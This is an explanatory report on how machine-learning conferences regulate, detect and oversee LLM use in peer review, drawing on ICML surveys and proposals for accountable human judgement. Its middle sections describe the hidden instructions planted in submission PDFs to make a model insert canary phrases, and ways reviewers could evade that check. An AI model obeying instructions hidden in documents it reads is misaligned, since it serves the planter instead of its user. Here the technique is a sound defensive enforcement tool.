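ICML adopted two policies because its reviewers were divided. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes two surveys of past reviewers from November 2025, with 150 and 74 responses. In the second, about 40% of respondents strongly preferred, as reviewers, a ban on LLMs, and about 30% strongly preferred limited use. About half wanted a ban on LLMs in reviews of their own papers. Roughly 40% would have found reviewing harder without AI help with writing, and might have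 refused to review.

When people had to choose a policy, they were less strict than the small surveys had suggested. Authors insisted on the ban for 29.4% of main-track papers, and only 16.2% of reviewers asked for it. Half of the reviewers were happy with either policy. The surveys may have been unrepresentative. Insisting on the ban also had a drawback, because any author who did so and was a reviewer too had to be willing to review without AI.

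The permissive policy is meant to let reviewers use a model to understand a paper but not to judge it. In ICML's published examples, a reviewer could ask a model about a mathematical concept or look for related work, but had to write the summary, the strengths and weaknesses and the overall judgement without it before using it to polish the text. ICML forbade model-written summaries because it wanted to keep human assessment central to reviewing.

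For 2027, ICLR has moved from simple disclosure to requiring records of model use. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who generates or edits part of a review with a model to submit their original, self-written assessment and their exchanges with the model. Authors do not see this material, but senior area chairs and program chairs may check it. If the review differs substantially from the original assessment, ICLR treats this as misrepresentation and may reject all of the reviewer's own papers. The policy also suggests the simpler option of submitting the unpolished text.

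Unlike a detector, this rule can show whether the criticisms came from the reviewer or a model. But it helps only when reviewers admit using a model or the organisers already suspect them. A reviewer determined to cheat could hide their use of a model, or have it write the "original" assessment too. The policy forbids this, but the organisers would have to prove it.

NeurIPS was stricter in 2026. Under the first version of its handbook, reviewers could use only the model the conference provided, and only on papers where they had permission. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) later reported that reviewers could still use chatbots for background research. Such differences between accounts must make the rule harder to follow.

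Smaller conferences vary as much. The *Policy for AI in Reviewing* of the 2027 conference on Quantum Information Processing allows AI as an assistive tool, but reviewers must still assess the paper themselves, verify any AI analysis they rely on and disclose what they did. The University of Warwick's *Reviewer Guidelines* for a 2027 conference on autonomous agents are stricter. They forbid reviewers to enter any text, figures, results or code from a submission into an AI system, although reviewers may use a tool to proofread the review. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the main language-processing conferences, permits tools that help check proofs.

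### How ICML detected uploaded papers

In March 2026, ICML announced that it had rejected 497 papers because of their authors' conduct as reviewers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers caught them. The organisers built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then added a hidden instruction to the paper's PDF, asking a model to include both phrases in the review. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF to a model and pasted its output into the review form, the review would usually contain both phrases. Software searched the reviews for these phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only reporting it.

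The random draw is what makes the method reliable. The dictionary contains about 14.4 billion possible pairs of phrases. Suppose that a reviewer who never touched a model happens to write eight phrases from the dictionary. Eight phrases form 28 pairs, so the chance that the paper's own pair is among them is

*28 / 14.4 billion = about 2 in a billion*

Roughly 53,000 reviews fell under the ban. At that rate, the chance of even one false match among them is about 1 in 10,000. The eight phrases are only an illustration, but the result matches the figure Agarwal and colleagues calculated for the conference. Unlike an AI-text detector, the method is unaffected by a reviewer's natural style, because the organisers drew the phrases without reference to anyone's writing.

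The check identified 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, all of whom had agreed not to use a model. ICML deleted those reviews. It also deleted every review by the 51 reviewers who had the phrases in more than half of their reviews, and removed those reviewers from the pool. The 497 rejected papers, about 2% of all submissions, belonged to 398 of the 506 reviewers, whom the authors had nominated to review in return for submitting. The other 108 reviewers had no such paper under consideration.

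A match is strong evidence that a model was given the paper and that some of its output ended up in the review. It does not show whether the criticisms were good or how much of the review the model wrote, and Agarwal and colleagues say they are not judging quality or intent. The penalty also applied to the reviewers' co-authors, who may not have known how their colleague was reviewing. That is harsh, but it gives research groups a reason to choose their reviewers carefully.

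Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method catches only the most careless use. A reviewer could find and delete the instruction, edit the phrases out, or discuss the paper with a model and then write the review unaided. The technique was also publicly known for almost the whole review period. Models don't always follow the instruction, though most did so more than 80% of the time in tests shortly before the submission deadline.

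### Other approaches to enforcement

NeurIPS also put hidden instructions in its 2026 papers, and ran into problems that are absent from ICML's account. Sören Auer of Leibniz University Hannover told The Transmitter that he sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which made some instructions visible. He assumed that the first paper's authors had planted them to get a good review, and initially rejected it. He changed his mind after finding similar text in a second paper. The organisers told reviewers who reported the text not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who did not report it might have marked down an honest author.

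The phrases seem to have been weaker evidence as well. The Transmitter's examples include "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing. If many papers share the same phrases, one reviewer can warn the others, and the calculation that protected innocent reviewers at ICML no longer applies. NeurIPS has declined to discuss the details, so it may have had other safeguards.

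Auer also objects on principle, because he thinks a trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages trust. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reports "overwhelming support" from researchers who were tired of pasted AI reviews. Both reactions are understandable, but the ICML reviewers who broke the rule had agreed to follow it, and breaking that promise also damages trust.

For its 2026 conference, ICLR concentrated on the quality of reviews instead. In November 2025 it threatened to reject the papers of reviewers who posted very poor reviews with false claims or invented references. According to its retrospective, ICLR ran two detectors on all the reviews and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had labelled entirely AI-generated. The area chairs then decided whether each review was poor, and the label alone carried no penalty. ICLR planned to remove reviewers from the pool if area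 chairs repeatedly flagged their reviews.

This protects a reviewer whom a detector has wrongly flagged, or who used a model but wrote a sound review. But area chairs have to spot the poor reviews, and a fluent review with a mistaken criticism may look fine to someone handling dozens of papers. Reviewers can also ignore the disclosure rule without penalty if nobody finds fault with their reviews.

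ACL Rolling Review may bar "highly irresponsible" reviewers from submitting in its next cycle, and lists AI-generated reviews among the possible grounds. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to give other conferences and journals, on request, the names of people who violated its ethics standards.

### What reviewers admitted

The anonymous survey after ICML 2026 found far more model use than the organisers had detected with hidden phrases. Of 732 reviewers who reported working under the ban, 165 (22.5%) said they had used a model. The organisers had caught 506 people, about 5% of all reviewers under the ban. Those people could not take part in the survey, so the two groups do not overlap. If the respondents were typical of those not caught, about 26% of reviewers under the ban used a model and the organisers caught fewer than one in five of them.

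The respondents were probably not quite typical, since reviewers who had received the top award for their work made up 41% of the sample, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Correcting for this raised the result only slightly, to 23.3%. A larger problem is that people may be reluctant to admit breaking a rule, even anonymously.

Results from the AI-text detector Pangram also suggest that the survey figure is too low. Among reviews by people who had asked for the ban, it classed only 59.0% as human-written. Some of the other 41% may reflect detector errors or the use of ordinary grammar checkers, which the ban allowed, but these are unlikely to explain all of it.

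Under the permissive policy, 155 of 425 reviewers (36.5%) reported at least one forbidden use. Many also did things the policy did not mention.

| Use of a model under the permissive policy | Status | Share of reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Checking technical correctness | Not mentioned | 40.7% |
| Brainstorming feedback, questions or unusual cases | Forbidden | 24.2% |
| Expanding notes into full text | Not mentioned | 22.8% |
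| Drafting an outline or part of the review | Forbidden | 16.2% |
| Dealing with the authors' replies | Not mentioned | 15.3% |
| Identifying strengths or weaknesses | Forbidden | 14.8% |

The most common use in the table shows how hard it is to separate understanding a paper from criticising it. Suppose that a reviewer asks a model to explain a proof, which the policy allows, and the explanation reveals that a step is missing. The model has identified a weakness, although the reviewer didn't ask for one. Leaving the error out of the review would be absurd. Any policy that relies on this distinction will have cases like this, because checking whether an argument works is part of understanding it.

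Reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful AI use often blamed their workload or said they did not know where the boundary was. Clearer examples might help those who were unsure of the boundary, but would do little for those with too many papers to review. Respondents most often suggested that conferences reduce workloads and match papers more closely to reviewers' expertise.

ICML also gave area chairs no specific guidance on using models, even though an area chair has more influence than any single reviewer. Of the 160 area chairs who responded, 75 had used a model. Those who described their use most often mentioned polishing their writing (47.2%) and combining the views of different reviewers (45.8%). Some who had not used a model said they were unsure whether they were allowed to. The ICLR policy avoids this problem by covering meta-reviews too.

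### Whether unenforceable limits still work

Many respondents to the ICML survey thought that no limit on AI use could be enforced, and considerable evidence supports this view. The hidden phrases missed most of the use that reviewers later admitted, and detectors cannot reliably separate permitted from forbidden use. Before the conference, Agarwal and colleagues had acknowledged that parts of the permissive policy, such as the requirement to use a private tool, could not realistically be enforced. They also knew that allowing AI polishing would make some detection tools useless, because traces of AI text would no longer prove a violation.

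Respondents drew opposite conclusions from this. Some wanted a complete ban because they thought any permitted use would gradually expand. Others thought that limits mainly "punish honest reviewers" and that conferences should judge the review, however the reviewer produced it. Kim, Deng and colleagues also cite an argument that bans mostly encourage people to hide their use of AI.

A rule can change behaviour even if the organisers rarely catch anyone breaking it. In ICML's randomised comparison of reviewers, the share of reviews that Pangram classed as human-written was about 13 percentage points higher under the ban. In the survey, 61.7% of the reviewers who explained why they had not used a model mentioned complying with the policy. Most of them could have used one with little risk, so they presumably complied because they had agreed to or because they thought the rule was right.

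The hidden phrases appeared in about 1.5% of reviews under the ban and 2.9% under the permissive policy, where ICML took no action. This comparison is weaker because it includes reviewers who chose their policy, and people who prefer a ban would presumably use models less anyway.

The limits therefore have some effect, but mostly on conscientious reviewers. Those reviewers give up a convenience, since 76.3% of the reviewers who used a model said it had saved them time. Authors seem to lose little from the uneven compliance, as the choice of policy had almost no effect on average scores. This also weakens the argument that a ban protects decisions. The better arguments for a ban are confidentiality and respect for authors who do not want a model involved.

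By that standard, ICML's ban did only part of its job. Papers at the conference had nearly four reviews each on average. If each of four reviewers had a 22.5% chance of using a model, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them did so would be

*1 − 0.775⁴ = 0.64*

An author who had insisted on a review without AI would then have had roughly a one in three chance that all four reviewers worked without a model. Some of the reviewers who used one may have done so only to polish their own sentences, without showing it the paper, so the chance that the manuscript was never given to a model was probably higher. Under the permissive policy, where 91.5% reported using a model, the chance that all four reviewers worked without one would have been close to zero.

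## Proposals for keeping human judgement accountable

Because venues can't reliably keep models out of reviewing, many proposals focus on what a responsible person must do with the models' output. Most start by making someone answerable for the review. Requiring a signature lets authors and editors know who is responsible for mistakes, but it doesn't ensure that the signer has the time or knowledge to find them.

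Claude Opus 4.5, for example, falsely complained that an air-quality study had not corrected its climate models. The correction was in the manuscript, so a reviewer who had worked through the methods would have deleted the complaint, but one who had read only the abstract and the AI review could have signed it in good faith. Flaws that the model missed are even harder to notice, because nothing in the AI review indicates where to look.

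In the ICML survey by Kim, Deng and colleagues, 83.7% of reviewers who had used a model said they read and verified its output "very" or "extremely" carefully. But reviewers may be poor judges of their own work. The researchers cite an experiment in which reviewers' confidence and self-rated expertise did not correlate with the quality of their reviews, as measured by objective criteria such as the absence of false claims.

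Respondents also disagreed about what makes a review one's own. Some thought the analysis had to come from the reviewer, while others thought it was enough that the reviewer could personally defend every claim. The second standard is easier to test, because a reviewer who understands a criticism can answer the authors' objections without going back to the model. But a reviewer who only defends the model's criticisms adds none of their own, so the paper gets one assessment instead of two.

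### Automation bias and anchoring

Even a capable reviewer may show automation bias, for example by copying a model's false criticism without opening the paper. Anchoring is the pull of an initial number or opinion on later judgements, and it can affect reviewers who do check. For example, a reviewer who sees that a model gave a paper 8 might read the paper carefully and settle on 7, when they would have given it 5 without seeing the model's score. Telling reviewers to check more carefully may therefore not prevent anchoring.

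The clearest experimental evidence on automation bias comes from outside peer review. Baumann and colleagues cite studies of data annotation and programming in which AI output measurably changed what people produced. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which "cognitive forcing" reduced overreliance on AI. This technique makes people think before they accept a machine's advice, for instance by having them make their own decision first.

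In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial to test for anchoring, where reviewers stick too closely to their own first scores when new information should change them. They recruited 108 researchers and designed the trial so that, without anchoring, one group's revised scores would match a control group's. The two groups' overall scores were almost the same (an effect size of 0.50, where 0.5 means no difference). A trial of this size could miss a small effect, and it tested people's attachment to their own opinions, which may differ from their deference to a machine.

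There seems to be no published trial in which reviewers saw an AI score or review before forming a view. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, points out that more than half of the committee members who answered AAAI's survey said the AI review had not changed their evaluation, but people can be anchored without noticing. One ICML reviewer admitted being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". The NeurIPS experiment should show whether access to a model changes reviews, but it doesn't vary whether reviewers consult the model before or after forming an opinion.

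Anchoring can also affect a second model used to check the first. Kim, Yoon and colleagues had a model rate several criticisms of each paper in one conversation, and its early assessments influenced later ones. In one case, it misinterpreted the paper and then misjudged criticisms that did apply. The researchers suggest starting a new conversation for each criticism, which is easy with a model but has no equivalent for a person who has already read an AI review.

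### Writing the review first

Reviewers can most directly avoid anchoring by reaching their own view before they see the AI review. One ICML respondent advised reviewers to "form all evaluations independently first" and use a model only to refine the wording. A conference could enforce this order by hiding its own AI review of a paper until the reviewer has submitted a report. The 2027 ICLR policy similarly requires anyone who uses a model on a review to write their own assessment.

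This order also preserves criticisms that the model would not have made, and organisers can compare the report before and after the AI review to see what changed. The cognitive-forcing experiment supports this order. People who have committed themselves in writing may ignore a good point from the model, but the trial by Liu and colleagues offers some evidence that reviewers can move away from their first scores.

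The main weakness of this arrangement is that it takes reviewers more time. Many use models because they are overworked, and they would now have to read the whole paper, write a report and then read an AI review as well. A conference also can't stop someone from consulting a private chatbot before writing the "independent" report. The arrangement would therefore work best if each reviewer had fewer papers.

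### Labelled AI reviews without scores

AAAI added a clearly labelled AI review without a score. The label keeps area chairs from mistaking the review for a human expert's, and without a score there is no number to average with the human ratings or anchor on.

There are good reasons to leave out the score. Verma describes a study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 language-processing conference. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and o3-mini accepted nearly all of them, and o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two thirds, although the conference had accepted less than a quarter of its submissions. How lenient the models were depends on whether the 137 papers were typical of all submissions. Newer models can also be too strict. Guo found that Claude Opus 5.5 accepted far fewer papers than human reviewers did.

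Even if the score is removed, a long list of weaknesses can give an area chair a low opinion of the paper. Limiting the number of criticisms and ordering them by importance might help, but the model would then be deciding which problems people see.

Researchers are divided on whether they want AI reviews. Of the 1,457 people who answered this question in the ICML survey, 31.7% supported a pilot in which authors could opt in, 22.2% wanted a pilot covering every submission and 29.9% opposed fully automated reviews. Baumann and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews. The two results are compatible, since someone may accept a pilot without wanting a permanent system.

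### AI comments on human reviews

ICLR's 2025 feedback tool addressed vague, mistaken or rude reviews, which are common with or without AI. It led reviewers to revise their reviews more often but left the assessment of the paper to them, so nobody had to check a model's opinion of it.

However, a tool of this kind can make a bad criticism more persuasive. Chen, Zhong and colleagues reproduce the tool's comments to one reviewer, who had complained that the experiments used only one family of language models, and an unpopular one. The tool called the suggestion to test another family "helpful" and proposed asking the authors to explain their choice. That would make the request clearer, but the tool's comments didn't address whether the extra experiment was necessary. An editor might then take an unreasonable request more seriously because it is specific and polite.

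The arrangement could also make reviews more alike. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study that raised concerns about losing individual reviewers' voices when senior reviewers used a tool to combine several reviews. The risk is smaller if the tool only prompts the reviewer with questions, such as which earlier study they have in mind, and the reviewer writes the answers.

### Disclosure and responsibility for every line

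Many venues already require reviewers to disclose AI use and answer for everything they submit. Kim, Deng and colleagues suggest a more informative disclosure form on which reviewers describe how they used AI, for example that they used several prompts to help verify a particular theorem. An area chair would then know which judgement to question. The researchers also want conferences to encourage disclosure without stigma, so that reviewers have less reason to hide their AI use.

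Hiding AI use is common in other kinds of work. The researchers cite a survey of 48,340 people in which roughly half of employees reported using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and more than half reported concealing their use and presenting AI output as their own. A disclosure rule will therefore miss many users, and people who disclose their AI use may attract more scrutiny than those who hide it.

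Many ICML respondents wanted conferences to stop policing AI use and punish bad reviews instead, for instance by banning the reviewer for several years or rejecting their own papers. This would treat a careless review the same way whether a person or a model wrote it, and would give reviewers a reason to check AI output. But someone has to identify the bad reviews, and authors, who have the most reason to report them, also complain about accurate criticism.

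Responsibility for every line is also limited to what the review includes. A reviewer may be able to defend all five criticisms in a report and still have missed a fatal error, which authors are unlikely to point out. Penalties for false statements could make this problem worse by encouraging short reviews that cover only safe points.

### An editor who decides and gives reasons

Most proposals leave the final decision to a person, usually an editor or area chair. UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* recommends that journals limit AI reviews to tasks they can validate, give authors a right to respond and leave final judgements to people. This helps prevent a model's output from becoming the decision by default. If the editor also has to explain which criticisms determined the decision, authors can see whether a false criticism affected it.

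Area chairs at ICLR 2025 seem to have done more than pass on a model's verdict, but models already help prepare many decisions. Some ICML area chairs used a model to combine reviewers' views. This can affect a decision as much as a recommendation can, because an objection missing from the model's summary may not reach the final discussion.

A weakness of this arrangement is that very few people do the checking. ICML had about 14 submissions and more than 50 reviews for every area chair, and nobody with that workload can reread every paper to verify every criticism. Area chairs can also ask a model to write their reasons, so a fluent explanation is poor evidence that anyone considered the case. Reasons are more useful if they address the authors' reply and cite specific evidence in the paper, which someone handling an appeal can check.

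### Logged tools and published reviews

Respondents to the ICML survey also often suggested that conferences provide an approved model and log what reviewers do with it, as NeurIPS does in its experiment. Conferences can learn from the logs how a reviewer used the model, which they cannot reliably tell from the finished text.

Evidence from a related task suggests that records of this kind help. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test by Luo and colleagues in which auditors tried to identify hidden methodological failures in research by AI systems. Audits based on the manuscript alone were 53.7% accurate, little better than guessing on a balanced set of cases. With records of the work, accuracy rose to 81.5%. The audits were of papers, not reviews, but a review can also leave out how its author reached a conclusion.

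Logs make an individual accountable only if organisers can link them to that person. NeurIPS replaces all identities with random strings, which protects participants and is sensible for research. But the organisers then can't use the logs to discipline a careless reviewer. A conference that kept names would have to decide who could read them and for how long. Reviewers worried about being watched could use another chatbot.

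Publishing reviews lets outsiders check them. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,000 machine learning researchers, in which respondents thought open review could deter AI-generated reviews as well as poor submissions. ICML published the 2026 reviews of accepted papers but not those of rejected papers, whose authors have the strongest reason to question the reviews. Publication puts less pressure on reviewers who remain anonymous, but naming them might discourage junior researchers from criticising senior ones.

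Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish the instructions, model versions and other details of any AI they use, so that independent researchers can test it. But authors could then test it too, and adjust their papers until it gave them a good review.

### AI feedback only for authors

If only the authors see the AI feedback, and see it before they submit, reviewers can't defer to it. False alarms also do less harm, because the authors know the paper and can dismiss them. Google's Paper Assistant Tool works this way at ICML and NeurIPS. Lemberger and colleagues surveyed researchers who had compared AI reviews with human ones. The researchers overwhelmingly preferred using AI to check their own work before submission over using it to replace human reviewers.

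Baumann and colleagues also think error detection currently suits authors better than reviewers. They cite false-positive rates of up to 35% and argue that tools need higher precision before they influence reviewers. In the ICML programme, only 1.6% of the authors who answered Jayaram and colleagues' survey said the feedback was of no use at all, though they had chosen to try it.

Feedback can still change research when it is kept private. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that even checks meant only to inform human reviewers will encourage more work of the kind that passes them. Authors may neglect theory or exploratory research in favour of visible signs of rigour. The same could happen with private feedback if thousands of authors follow one tool's advice. In the rewriting experiment by Baumann and colleagues, the average similarity between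 papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529 after a model revised them.

The arrangement also does little to solve the shortage of reviewers. Better papers may be quicker to review, but it doesn't reduce the number of submissions, and could increase it by making papers easier to prepare. It is probably the safest of these uses of AI and the one that helps conferences least with decisions.

### Conditions for automating reviews

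All of these arrangements keep human reviewers. Baumann and colleagues propose two conditions that an AI system must meet before it could take over any of the reviewers' judgement. It must preserve the diversity of expert feedback, and authors must not be able to easily raise the scores it gives without improving the science.

They argue that current systems fail both. On a scale where identical texts score 1, AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews. The AI scores also correlated more strongly with one another (0.49) than with human scores (0.15). They cite the rewriting experiment as evidence that authors can manipulate the scores.

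Their main argument is that human reviewers are wrong or biased in different ways, so some of their errors cancel out, whereas similar models share the same biases. Wei and colleagues' results on panels of models support this view.

The diversity condition is hard to apply because reviews can be similar for good or bad reasons. Three reviewers may all have found the same fatal error, or they may share the same blind spots, and text similarity can't distinguish between the two. A better test would have independent experts judge whether the common criticisms were correct and identify what all the reviewers had missed. The condition matters less when one AI review supplements several human ones, provided the human reviewers don't copy it.

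Baumann and colleagues call these conditions necessary but not sufficient, because a system could be diverse and hard to manipulate but still give bad advice. Even if the advice were good, a conference would have to decide who answers for the system's failures and how much oversight to give up for speed. They want researchers to settle such questions through trials and public discussion before deployment. They also argue that the prospect of better AI does not justify using a system that fails now.

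### Who may judge

In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (October 2026), Wang, Spinde and colleagues propose limiting how much influence any single judgement can have before someone else has checked it. They argue that nobody can verify at the time of a decision whether a paper is novel or important enough, and that reviewers can only partly verify whether its methods are sound. This leaves no reliable standard for training a better reviewer, human or AI, or for proving that one is better.

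One proposal has four principles. Whoever writes a criticism should not also decide how much it counts towards acceptance. An independent evaluator should check every judgement that could affect the outcome. Authors and others should be able to challenge these judgements and have them reversed. If a poorly supported judgement influences a decision, the record should show both the judgement and its correction.

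If a reviewer recommends rejection because an experiment lacks a control, for example, the evaluator checks whether the control is really missing, whether the reviewer has understood the purpose of the experiment, and whether the omission is serious enough to justify rejection. This check takes less work than a second full review, and it lets the evaluator accept a criticism as true while finding the penalty excessive.

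In one version of the system, people and models check each other in two tracks. In one track, a model writes a critique without a score, and people record where they agree, where they disagree and what it left out before forming their own judgements. In the other, people write the critiques, and a model assigns each critique the rating that fits it best and examines the evidence the critique gives. The editor receives the results of both tracks and makes the decision.

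Wang and colleagues had four people supervise ChatGPT-5.1's critique of one borderline submission. All four found this easier than ordinary reviewing. That is encouraging for workload but may be a warning about oversight, since only two chose to consult the manuscript. Without consulting it, a supervisor can judge whether a criticism sounds reasonable but not whether it is true. The area chair found the decision neither clearly easier nor clearly harder.

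Wang and colleagues expect a single model to apply a more consistent standard than a group of people, but changes between model versions could shift that standard sharply. The premise is convincing for novelty and importance but weaker for correctness, because tests with known errors allow researchers to compare reviewers, at least on the kinds of mistakes those tests contain.

### A larger role for AI reviews

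King and Worthington think their results justify considering greater changes. Turner reports that one option is for journals to publish an official review prompt. Authors would revise their paper in response to the AI review, then submit the final review with a letter explaining any remaining disagreements. The editor, who would still make the decision, would read these alongside a second AI review produced with a private prompt, and call in human reviewers for hard cases.

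This could save authors months and reviewers many hours. It would also let authors answer criticisms before anyone judged the paper. Turner notes that Paul Bloom, who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, made a similar, half-serious proposal. Bloom argues that AI should be compared with the typical reviewer, who is tired and unpaid. After submitting a paper of his own, he gave it to Claude, which recommended rejection and asked for two more studies. He wished he had asked it earlier.

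In March 2026 Turner and two colleagues proposed using AI for quality control and having people judge novelty and feasibility. Turner now thinks this was perhaps too conservative for the part of reviewing that helps authors improve a paper, but he would still leave publication decisions to an accountable person.

King and Worthington acknowledge "concerning downsides" to relying on AI reviews, and Dolan raises the concern that widespread reliance could make scientific thinking more uniform. Better reviews of individual papers would not prevent this. If every journal used a few similar models, an unusual approach that one model rated poorly might face the same objection at every journal, whereas today its author can hope for a more sympathetic reviewer at the next one.

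The official prompt also gives authors a reason to write for the model. A private prompt for the second review would help, but perhaps not much, because the rewriting in Baumann and colleagues' experiment raised scores from three different models. The authors' letter is a good way to expose false criticisms, since authors have every reason to contest them, but it won't expose serious flaws that the model missed. When a case seems easy, the editor would be the only disinterested person able to notice such flaws, and the case may seem easy because the model missed one.

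### Whether weaker reviewers can oversee stronger models

Under any of these proposals, the overseer may be worse at reviewing than the model. In the Harvard study, Claude made about a third as many false claims about the papers as the well-paid experts did. A person with a higher error rate could make the review worse by overruling the model, but their approval adds nothing if they never overrule it.

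This objection is strongest when the person has to repeat the model's work. Checking a specific criticism is often much easier. GPT-5.2 identified a mismatch between a formula in a physics paper and the published algorithm. An expert who would not have searched for the mismatch could confirm it by comparing the two. A reference is also easy to look up. But to check a criticism that an experiment is unoriginal or a method unsuitable, the overseer may need as much knowledge as the original reviewer.

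A weaker reviewer can also help by finding different problems. If a model and a person find serious flaws independently, the share that at least one of them finds is

*combined detection rate = 1 − (1 − model's rate) × (1 − person's rate)*

Suppose the model finds 70% of a paper's errors and the person finds 20%. Together they find 76%, even though the person is much worse at finding errors. If the person reads only the AI review, the combined rate stays at 70%. The benefit therefore depends on the person reading the paper separately, which also takes the most time.

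In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. In each of the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. This suggests that human reviewers should spend some time looking for missing information, but it doesn't show that they would have caught the seven, and human reviewers miss many planted errors too. The expert study of *Nature*-family papers gives better evidence of what specialists add, because the specialists often recognised that a model's criticism ignored normal practice in their field.

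Defenders of human oversight can also reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. An editor can explain a decision, hear an appeal, correct a mistake and lose the job after repeated failures. Authors may value this accountability even when the editor is no more accurate than a model. In the ICML survey, 11.8% of the reviewers who explained why they had not used a model regarded reviewing as a human duty, whatever models could do. Some felt they owed authors the same personal attention they wanted for their own work. Erz likewise thinks King and Worthington's results raise a basic question about what science is for.

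This reply is convincing for decisions about priorities, such as whether a journal should publish more exploratory work, but much less so for factual questions. If a model correctly finds that a proof fails, an accountable editor who overrules it has still made a mistake, and that mistake harms the paper's readers. Such disputes need more evidence, perhaps from a second expert or a new run of the code, rather than a decision based on the editor's authority.

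Accountability also becomes unfair if the accountable person has no real chance to find the errors. An area chair who must approve dozens of reviews in a weekend can be blamed for a model's mistake they couldn't have prevented. A venue could test its arrangements by adding false criticisms to AI reviews of already published papers and asking its reviewers to correct the reviews under normal time limits. If the reviewers missed most of the false criticisms, the venue would need to give them more time or fewer papers before relying on their signatures.
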